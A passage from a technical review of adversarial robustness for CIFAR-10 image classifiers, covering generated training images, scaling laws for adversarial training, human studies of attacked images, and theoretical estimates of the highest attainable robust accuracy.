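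Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model trained on a huge collection of web images, improved robust accuracy less than EDM, which was trained only on CIFAR-10. Stable Diffusion raised WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 63.60%, while EDM raised it to 64.09%. Huang and colleagues did not adapt Stable Diffusion to CIFAR-10's tiny images, which may explain the difference.

### How the classifier's features change

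Generated images and alignment both raise robust accuracy, but they change the classifier's features in different ways. Huang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a network's features vary most, then let the classifier use only the top few. They measured how many directions it needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy and how many gave the highest robust accuracy.

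| Training of WRN-28-10 | Directions needed for clean accuracy | Directions giving the highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 14 | 9 |
| Original images and alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Original and generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Generated images and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Generated images concentrated the information about the classes in slightly fewer directions (11 instead of 14), but this drop is too small to be strong evidence. Alignment spread the information over many more directions. Using too many directions lowered robust accuracy, which suggests that attacks exploit directions that matter little for unaltered images.

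Huang and colleagues connect the drop in directions to a finding in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) that diffusion-model images are easier to classify than real ones. If the generated images are clear examples of their classes, a classifier can separate them with fewer features. Huang and colleagues therefore doubt the assumption in earlier work that generated images help mainly because of their quality.

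They did not test this idea, and the sampling experiment limits how much it can explain. With the number of images and the generator's weights unchanged, better sampling raised the gain from 3.4 points to 9.0, so quality as measured by FID clearly matters. But image sets with a low FID may also contain clearer examples of their classes, and class conditioning and confidence filtering probably have the same effect. Comparing sets with the same FID but different difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

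Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at a different kind of dimension. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio

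$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance of the images along direction j. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The network therefore gives confident labels to a vast range of images that look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In a simple model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension grows from very low to 3,072.

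Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was correlated with lower dimension. Several of these networks, including those of Sehwag, Wang and Bartoldson and their colleagues, had trained on generated images. The most robust network still had a ratio of about 250, 25 times that of photographs. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio for deer was only 80, and some of the sampled images looked like deer.

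This evidence is weaker than it seems. The sampling starts from noise, which varies in all directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples remain almost pure noise and their dimension stays high. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the way dimension is measured. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, since they are typically only 60 to 70% confident even on test images they classify correctly. Salvatore and colleagues also did not compare the same network trained with and without generated images, so the lower dimension may come from other differences in training.

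If they are right that dimension is the obstacle, more images of the same kind address it only indirectly. Original and generated images are both close to photographs, and adversarial training covers only small changes to them, so the usual loss does not directly penalize a confident label for an image of noise. Their result does not conflict with the benefits of alignment, because alignment increased the number of directions in the classifier's internal features, not in the set of images it accepts.

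## Scaling laws and the accuracy they predict with unlimited data

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a network's error changes as its size, training data or computation grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$L(X) = L_\infty + A X^{-\alpha}$$

X is the resource, L is the loss, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large X becomes. Every tenfold increase in X shrinks the loss above L∞ by the same factor. If the exponent α is 0.23, that factor is 0.59, so each tenfold increase removes 41% of the remaining loss above L∞. Experiments with a fixed training length show where one network's accuracy levels off, while a scaling law estimates where accuracy would level off if the network, the image set and the amount of training all grew together.

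### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that account for the quality of generated images. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images at seven levels of quality. Five levels came from EDM, with 5 to 20 denoising steps and FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. The other two came from PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models (FID 1.76), and Discriminator Guidance (FID 1.65). For three of the EDM levels, the largest set had 30 million images.

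These runs used no original photographs and trained on nearly every image only once. The number of images, D, therefore measures both the variety of the data and the length of training. A benefit from larger D in the scaling law may come as much from more training steps as from more samples, since Wang and colleagues had already found that longer training on the same images helped.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the loss on test images after a 40-step PGD attack. They used the TRADES loss and converted it to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own runs:

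$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Accuracy against this attack is about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

### The formula term by term

They tried three ways of fitting the results. Approach 1 takes the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of computation and fits a power law with no floor. Approach 2 adds a floor and the effect of image quality. With N for the number of parameters, its formula is

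$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

- The first term is the loss from limited network size. The fit gave A = 6.69 and α = 0.24.
- The second is the loss from limited data and training, with B = 9.89 and β = 0.23. Because ζ is −0.28, this term is smaller for poor images, which means that there is less to gain from adding more of them.
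- The third is the floor. E is 0.48 and ϵ is 0.16, so a higher FID raises the loss that remains with unlimited size and data.

The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues shows how large the terms are in practice. It has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images, but only 300 million of its generated images were different, 100 million from each of the three best generators. About one image in eight was an original photograph, so each photograph appeared roughly 1,250 times. Setting D to 500 million and FID to 1.65 gives these approximate values:

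| Part of the predicted loss | Loss | Robust accuracy it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor with a perfect generator | 0.48 | 10 points |
| Rise in the floor from the generator's errors | 0.08 | 6 points |
| Limited images and training | 0.08 | 6 points |
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4 points |

The total corresponds to about 74% robust accuracy against PGD, or 73% under AutoAttack. This is close to the measured AutoAttack figure of 73.71%, even though the formula ignores the photographs and the repeated images. By this account, no single shortage explains most of the errors. The limits of the generator, of the data and training, and of the network's size each account for several points of error, and the largest part of the error would remain if all these limits were removed.

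Approach 3 gives the generator a different role:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \Big(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta} + E + \epsilon\log(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

Here B/D shrinks as images are added, but the term next to it does not. Once B/D is the smaller of the two, further images have little effect. Bartoldson and colleagues introduced this form because Approach 2 fitted the worst images badly, whereas Approach 3 fits all seven levels. Its constants (B = 7,000, Q = 0.007, κ = 0.6, β = 0.22) show how the useful number of images depends on quality. The two terms in the bracket are equal at roughly these sizes:

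| FID | Images |
|---|---|
| 35.54 | 300,000 |
| 6.79 | 30 million |
| 2.48 | 400 million |
| 1.65 | 1 billion |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because small changes in the formula's constants shift them a lot. For the best EDM images, with an FID of 1.82, the formula also gives about a billion images, far more than the 20 million at which WRN-28-10 stopped gaining. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues reused their images, so their network could keep training without new ones.

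### Dividing a budget between size and images

The computation for a training run is close to 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations. For each image, the attack and the weight update cost about as much as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with three in ordinary training. (The factor is nine and not eleven because the attack steps do not need gradients for the weights.)

With a fixed amount of computation, training a larger network means using fewer images. In Approach 2, the best network size grows as computation to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as computation to the power 0.52. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about three times as large, and the number of images should slightly more than triple. With the worst images, the exponents in Approach 1 are 0.73 and 0.27, so most of any added computation should go to a larger network.

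All three approaches implied that the 2023 record network, WRN-70-16, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with WRN-82-8, the 79-million-parameter network that reached 71.59% and beat the 2023 record by 0.9 points. Because WRN-82-8 is smaller, the same computation can train it on roughly 340 million images instead of 100 million.

This test was demanding because the fit had excluded networks with under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, a range where the smallest networks had done worse than the formula predicted. But the test did not isolate network size, because WRN-82-8 also had images from three generators and far fewer repeats. Further runs on the same budget are better evidence for the recommended size, because robust accuracy fell as the networks grew.

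Comparing WRN-82-8 with the record network gives a second check on the law. The record network used about seven times as much computation, with similar images. Approach 2 predicts a gain of about 2.5 points, and the measured gain was 2.1, so the law works reasonably well slightly beyond the runs used to fit it.

### The predicted ceiling

A perfect generator would have an FID of 0. Approach 2 then has a floor of 0.48, which the straight line converts to about 90% robust accuracy. These are its predictions when the budget is divided in the best way:

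| Operations | PFGM++ images | Perfect generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (about the record run) | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match them. That would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. The published constants imply a network of about 3 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images, with accuracy still slightly below the human estimate, though within a point or two.

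### More images or a better generator

In Approach 2, the predicted loss at 10²⁵ operations is 0.61 with PFGM++ images. Unlimited PFGM++ images and an unlimited network could lower it to 0.56, raising accuracy by about 4 points. A perfect generator with the same 10²⁵ operations would lower it to 0.53, raising accuracy by about 6 points. With both improvements, the loss would fall to 0.48.

For Approach 3, the loss with PFGM++ images is 0.63 at 10²⁵ operations, and more data and size would lower it only to about 0.62. The paper lists a floor of 0.55, which would imply a possible reduction of 0.08, but that floor omits the generator term inside the bracket. As D grows without limit, the bracket falls to (Q × FID)^κ rather than zero. This term is about 0.07 for PFGM++, and adding it to the listed floor gives the limit of about 0.62.

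| Loss | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PFGM++, 10²⁵ operations | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| PFGM++, unlimited images and size | 0.56 | about 0.62 |
| Perfect generator, 10²⁵ operations | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Perfect generator, unlimited images and size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Reduction from unlimited images and size | 0.05 | about 0.01 |
| Reduction from a perfect generator | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Both formulas predict that improving the generator could raise robust accuracy more than other changes could at this budget, but they disagree about how much those other changes could add. In Approach 3, accuracy with PFGM++ images is already close to its predicted limit at 10²⁵ operations.

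The order is different at the scale of the record run. At 10²¹ operations, Approach 2 implies that unlimited images and model size would remove 0.14, and a perfect generator only 0.06. Unlimited computation is unrealistic, though, and ten times the computation would remove about 0.03. A perfect generator would therefore remove more than a hundredfold increase in computation would.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

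The largest run with 100 million images took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as the smallest. Reaching human-level accuracy is estimated to take four billion times as many operations as that largest run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can change from one range to another.

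The formulas already give very different predictions at 10²⁵ operations. With PFGM++ images, Approach 1 predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below Approach 2's floor, the lowest loss that formula allows. The straight line used to convert loss to robust accuracy gives 88% for Approach 1, 80% for Approach 2 and 79% for Approach 3. Approach 1 has no floor, so it must eventually fail, but the runs do not show where the loss would level off. The maximum robust accuracy with a perfect generator also depends on the formula, since Approach 3's floor of 0.52 corresponds to 87% rather than 90%.

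An apparent floor in robust error can be temporary, as it would be in a task constructed by Prach and Lampert (2024) in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Each input has d − 1 numbers that are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every pattern of these numbers. One more number reveals the label but is so small that an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to know the label of each pattern, and it can only guess for patterns it has never seen. Its error would look flat until the training set covered a sizable share of the patterns.

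Suppose there are 32 such numbers, giving about 4.3 billion patterns. A learner that memorizes every pattern it sees would have 50.0% robust accuracy after a million examples and 51.2% after 100 million. A curve fitted to those results would show an error floor near 50%. But after 10 billion examples, robust accuracy would be about 95%. Photographs are unlikely to behave like this, because similar images usually share a label. Still, the example shows that a good fit over one range does not prove that a floor exists.

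Another weakness of the prediction for a perfect generator is that no run used images with an FID below 1.65, so the formula extrapolates the trend in loss from that value to zero. FID is also an imperfect guide to how useful images are, as the generator comparison by Sehwag and colleagues showed. A generator that only copied the original photographs would have an FID near zero but add no variety. A test with tens of millions of new, correctly labelled photographs would be more convincing, but no such collection exists for CIFAR-10.

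The conversion from loss to accuracy is another extrapolation. The straight line fits the observed runs closely (R² = 0.98), but Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it only to networks trained on Discriminator Guidance images, and the predicted floor is far below the losses they observed. The relationship must also bend somewhere, since the line gives 126% accuracy at a loss of zero. In addition, a network can have some loss without making errors. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident in their correct answers, and a network that gave every image's true class a probability of 65% would make no errors but have a cross-entropy loss of 0.43. A floor of 0.48 could therefore correspond to an accuracy somewhat different from 90%.

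Finally, the law describes one family of networks on one dataset. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, a new data distribution or training method can change both the slope and the floor. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record network with fewer parameters and about as much training, which suggests that the restriction to one family matters. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for tests on other datasets and with transformers.

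### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion about computation by a different route. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some networks had one million DDPM images and others had none. They divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the best AutoAttack result from each and fitted

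$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the computation raises robust accuracy from 60% to 61.4%. Approach 2 of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of about 2.4 points from 10²¹ to 10²² operations. Growth is probably slower with the first exponent because Debenedetti and colleagues had at most one million generated images, so extra computation could not add new ones. Accuracy grew considerably faster in their runs with generated images than in those without.

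Their formula covers two orders of magnitude and explains 76% of the variation in the best results. It sets no upper limit on accuracy, so it can't be used to estimate where accuracy would level off. Unrecorded details of training can also matter a lot. When they trained a network following Gowal and colleagues' description, they reached only 59.92% accuracy, compared with the reported 63.58%. By their formula, making up that difference would take several hundred times the computation.

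A September 2025 study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, appears to show that model size matters far more than the amount of training data. Across 36 existing image classifiers, attack success rates were 3.2 points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times more parameters. Larger models had usually trained on more images, and when the study fitted both factors together, the effect of data fell to 0.46 points, while the effect of size fell only to 12.5.

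These figures are hard to apply to adversarial training. Apart from a separate fine-tuning experiment, the networks were trained on unattacked images. The attacks did not use the networks' internals and were not limited to 8/255. They included colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic versions of the same subject. The models also differed in architecture, training method and how carefully their data was selected. For example, DINOv2-G had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million curated images, while models trained on about 155 times as many nearly matched it. The number of training images can therefore be a poor guide to robustness, but this comparison does not measure what generated images add against a bounded attack.

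Prach and Lampert found that the amount of training data was the main factor in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They did not attribute the poor test results to a lack of capacity, because their robust networks could fit the training images well. *Lipschitz Thinking* summarizes their result as a logarithmic law in which doubling the training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. Such a law can hold only over a limited range. If the 5% means percentage points and the law held indefinitely, going from one million images to 10 million would add about 17 points. Altstidl and colleagues measured a gain of 0.1 with generated images, though in other networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified networks to a billion parameters and adds diffusion-generated images for some of its CIFAR results.

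The newest scaling measurements concern text instead of images. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that conclusions from a fixed amount of attack computation are limited, because attackers can also use more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore measured what it takes to bring a given attack's success rate below 10%. In spam classifiers built on language models, the number of adversarial training examples needed fell with model size N as N^(−0.42), so a model ten times larger needed about 62% fewer. Each example took more computation to process, however, so total computation still rose roughly as N^0.6. When training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target.

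## How much robust accuracy is attainable at all

Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist for many tasks, because people recognize most images and small changes do not mislead them. If this holds for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, better training could in principle remove nearly all the remaining robust error. But the scaling law that levels off near 90% suggests that some of the error is unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to people to find out why.

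### The attacked images that people misclassify

A research team ran AutoAttack on its record network and saved the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the network got wrong. Three members of the team sorted the attacked images into the ten classes and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 supplied a fourth set of answers. The same three people then classified the original versions of those images.

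On average, the people named the original class of about 1,675 attacked images, or 64%. To get a figure for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the network had done:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

GPT-4 recognized 44% of the 2,629 images, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

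They then looked for invalid attacked images, meaning those that no longer fit their original label. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (7.27% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images show no clear object.

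Without the 727 invalid images, the test set has 9,273 images. The network classifies 7,371 of them correctly, so its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human estimate rises to 96.46%.

By this count, invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors. The other 72% are on images whose original class people could still recognize, so invalid images are not the main reason the best networks fail on about a quarter of the test set.

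### How reliable the human estimate is

People also made mistakes on the original images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, which implies that they got roughly 85% to 89% of the originals right, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a difference in percentage points. Of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%, about 3 to 4 would therefore remain without any attack, and the attack accounts for about 6. Some mistakes on the originals are unsurprising, because the 2,629 images include about 632 that the network misclassifies even unaltered, and some of those are probably hard for people too.

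The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes the estimate too high, because the raters never saw these images and people sometimes misclassify ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Each percentage point of error on these images would lower the estimate by about 0.7 points.

Another reason to expect a lower figure is that AutoAttack was designed to mislead the network rather than people. An attacker who could search for changes that mislead people might find more of them. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not measure how people would perform if they were the target.

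The choice of raters could bias the result in either direction. All three belonged to the team, so they knew the dataset and probably the study's purpose. They had no special training, and more practised raters might have recognized more images. They also saw each attacked image before its original, so practice may have helped them with the originals and made the attack look more harmful than it was. Three people are too few to show how much judgements vary, although accuracy fell by at least 21% for each of them. The team has put some of the images in a public online quiz to collect more answers.

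CIFAR-10's low resolution also affects the share of invalid images. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, an animal's head may take up a few dozen pixels, and a small change to those can remove the only visible difference between a cat and a dog. The share could be quite different for larger photographs.

The corrected network score of 79.49% may be too high. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 successes may also be invalid, in which case the network gets credit for naming a class that people can no longer see in the image.

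LLNL, the US national laboratory where the team works, describes the human result as corroborating the scaling law's 90%. Both figures support the idea that some attacked images have lost their original class. But their close agreement adds little, since a human result of 86% or 93% would probably have looked like agreement too. The scaling-law figure falls to about 87% with the team's other formula, and the human figure could easily be several points off for the reasons above. The two figures also measure different things. The first is a limit for wide residual networks trained on unlimited perfect images, and the second is how well three people recognized images made to fool one particular network.

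### Other evidence on what people see

The strongest evidence that small changes can alter what people see comes from larger images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*) attacked four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training. People recruited online saw each attacked image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

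The attacks designed to fool the ordinary network had little effect on people. Attacks of the same size designed to fool an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. People were still more robust than the network, since misleading them as often took a change about twice as large.

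These changes had a Euclidean length of 30, or about 20/255 per colour value if spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values. That exceeds the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show how often changes within that limit mislead people. It does suggest that attacks on robust networks are more likely to produce invalid images than attacks on ordinary ones, because a robust network often fails only when the image resembles another class, while an ordinary network fails after changes that mean nothing to a person. Invalid images may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as networks improve.

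*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers some informal evidence for smaller images at the usual limit of 8/255. It examined successful attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier and found that changes within this limit "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way, but it gives no count.

People resist other kinds of attack well. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes behind geometric masks that had fooled several networks. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. People may have done well because the masks cover parts of the object without reshaping it into something else.

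Robust networks sometimes make errors that people would not. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used BigGAN to create 1,008 images on which a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier might assign a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched a given person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

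The result for the four classifiers is less striking than it looks, because their average has to be about 50%. The two classifiers always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were not photographs altered within a fixed limit, so the experiment does not measure how many attacked images are invalid. But it shows that robust classifiers still make many mistakes on images that people find fairly clear.

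Similarity to human vision is also a weak predictor of robustness across networks in general. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) compared 144 models and found that their average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 6% of the variation in robust accuracy. The attacks were much weaker than usual, with a perturbation limit of 1/255 or less.

### How far apart the classes are

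A classifier may be able to correctly label an attacked image that people misclassify. If an attack makes an image of a horse look like a dog, the image may still contain traces of the original that a program could use. Error is unavoidable only if the same attacked image could have come from either class, which requires an original horse image and an original dog image within twice the perturbation limit of each other.

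Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Two images must be within 0.063 of each other, twice the usual perturbation limit, for the same perturbed image to be within the limit of both. Even the closest pair is more than three times that far apart.

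Li and colleagues' theorems assume that classes are at least 2r apart and attacks are smaller than r. A perfectly robust classifier exists under these conditions, and Yang and colleagues showed how to construct one by giving each input the label of the class with the nearest member. An attacked image of a horse is less than r from the original and more than r from every image of another class, so the nearest class is still "horse". For the images in CIFAR-10, this would work for attacks up to about 27/255.

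Building this classifier requires knowing every image of each class, including the test images. If only the training images were known, a new horse image might be closer to a training image of a dog than to any of a horse. The theorem therefore shows that these images can be classified robustly, but not that a network could learn to do so from 50,000 examples.

The measurement also can't show that horses and dogs are far apart among all possible photographs. If every colour value in an image were a random number between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decided the label, no classifier could do better than 50%, even without an attack. Yet in a set of 60,000 such images, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 0.9 apart, roughly four times the distance in CIFAR-10, because two unrelated images nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values. Classes can therefore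 be far apart in a finite sample even when they overlap completely in the population.

Clear photographs of horses and dogs surely don't overlap completely. But if an attack can turn a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a dog, someone could probably photograph a real dog that looks much the same. That photograph would be close to the original horse picture, and CIFAR-10 is far too small to contain one by chance. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove that the classes are separated across the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs are rare enough to be absent from the test set, so high robust accuracy on it should still be possible.

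Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned the same idea into a lower bound on robust error for two classes:

1. Link two images of different classes if an attack can make them identical.
2. Match as many linked images as possible into pairs, using each image only once.
3. Count one error for every pair, because a classifier can give the shared attacked image only one label.

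If 100 pairs can be formed from 2,000 images of each class, any classifier must get at least 100 of the 4,000 images wrong, an error of 2.5%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this bound on these images.

For CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 (cats and horses in the usual numbering). The bound was zero for every limit up to about 0.2 (51/255), which includes 8/255. This agrees with the distances found by Yang and colleagues. Later work, such as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025), extends the theory to more than two classes, but this would not change the result for the CIFAR-10 training set, because no two images of different classes are close enough to form a pair.

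The bound has the same weakness as the distance measurement. It is exact for a fixed set of images, but for the random images with coin-toss labels it would also be zero.

### Estimates that go beyond the sample

Researchers have to make assumptions about photographs outside the dataset to draw any conclusions about them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, started from the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. They estimated how the images of each class are distributed by placing a smooth bump on every known image and summing the bumps. They then spread each distribution out by the perturbation limit and counted the inputs that lie too close to a class boundary or where the classes overlap.

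For CIFAR-10 this gave a maximum certified accuracy of 67.49% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. That is slightly above the 62.84% that the best certified network had reached by 2023. The argument is meant to cover every classifier, but the network of Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71% against AutoAttack at 8/255, and a network that resists all changes up to 8/255 also resists those up to 2/255. The 67.49% estimate is therefore almost certainly too low. It could be correct only if AutoAttack overstated that network's robust accuracy by more than six points, which is unlikely for a plain adversarially trained network.

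The method has two likely sources of error. With only a few thousand images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps, because wide bumps merge classes that narrow ones leave separate. The method also counts every input near a class boundary as an error, although a classifier could get some of those inputs right by moving its boundary away from the more crowded side.

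The underlying idea is still sound, because some CIFAR-10 labels are uncertain. Zhang and Sun note that in CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the dataset, people disagreed on more than a third of the images. The highest attainable robust accuracy also depends on how strictly robustness is defined. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that if a classifier only has to resist most changes up to a given size, its unavoidable error is bounded by that of a classifier that must resist every change up to a much smaller size.

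Another possible cause of unavoidable error is concentration. In some high-dimensional distributions, any set containing a few percent of the inputs lies close to almost all the others. If a classifier gets even a few percent of such inputs wrong, an attacker can cause an error by making a small change to nearly any input. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses the term "intrinsic robustness" for the highest robustness any classifier could reach on a dataset.

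To measure concentration, researchers choose a clean error rate and look for a set containing that share of images, with as few other images as possible within the allowed perturbation distance. The share of images in the set or within that distance of it is the lowest robust error that concentration allows. Mahloujifar and colleagues introduced the first general method for doing this on real datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best set they found gives a robust error of 18.1%.

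Prescott and colleagues reduced this figure to 6.3% in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They searched only among half-spaces, the sets of all points on one side of a flat boundary, and found a better set for the same dataset, so the earlier figure had reflected the limits of the search. Their result means that concentration alone allows a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, close to the clean accuracy they assumed. They conclude that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

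A network may not be able to learn to confine its errors to such a convenient set. Real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous images, which may lie outside that set. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore uses CIFAR-10H to search only among sets of images whose labels people disagree about. Narrowing the search cannot lower the estimated error, so the resulting limit on robust accuracy is no higher than without the restriction. Some of the most uncertain images are mislabeled in CIFAR-10 itself, so a classifier that agrees with people is marked wrong on them even without an attack.

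### Why the estimates differ

| Method | Source | Perturbation limit | Highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 90.46% |
| Distance between classes | Yang and colleagues | 8/255 | 100% for the images in the dataset |
| Optimal transport | Bhagoji and colleagues | 8/255 | 100% for 4,000 images from two classes |
| Bayes error | Zhang and Sun | 2/255 | 67.49% |
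| Concentration, 2019 | *Empirically Measuring Concentration* | 8/255 | 81.9% |
| Concentration, 2021 | *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* | 8/255 | at least 93.7% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from what each method assumes about the space between known photographs. The distance and transport calculations treat that space as empty, so they show no conflict between classes. Zhang and Sun fill it with smooth bumps and find a lot of conflict. The human raters draw on a lifetime of seeing animals and vehicles. That experience is probably a better guide to what other photographs could look like, but it can't be turned into a proof.

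The methods also differ in which label they count as correct. Benchmarks use the original image's label, so a classifier that calls the dog-like horse a dog is marked wrong. The concentration estimates use the true class of the attacked image, so the same answer would be right if the image now really shows a dog. Invalid images therefore lower the human figure but not the concentration figures, and the 90.46% and 93.7% do not contradict each other.

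All the estimates that remain plausible put the limit well above what networks achieve now. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network is about 17 points below their estimate of human accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' transformer, at 74.97%, is about 15 points below it. Even if the true human figure were 85%, the transformer would still be about 10 points short, and invalid images do not explain that gap.

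Invalid images could also do harm during training, where they are harder to notice. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example where the ten-step attack used in adversarial training makes a horse look like a dog, or like something between the two. The training label is still "horse", so the network learns to classify some dog-like images as horses. Generated images go through the same attack, so adding more of them would not remove this problem. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest leaving invalid images out of both training and testing, but nobody has measured how much robust accuracy this would add.
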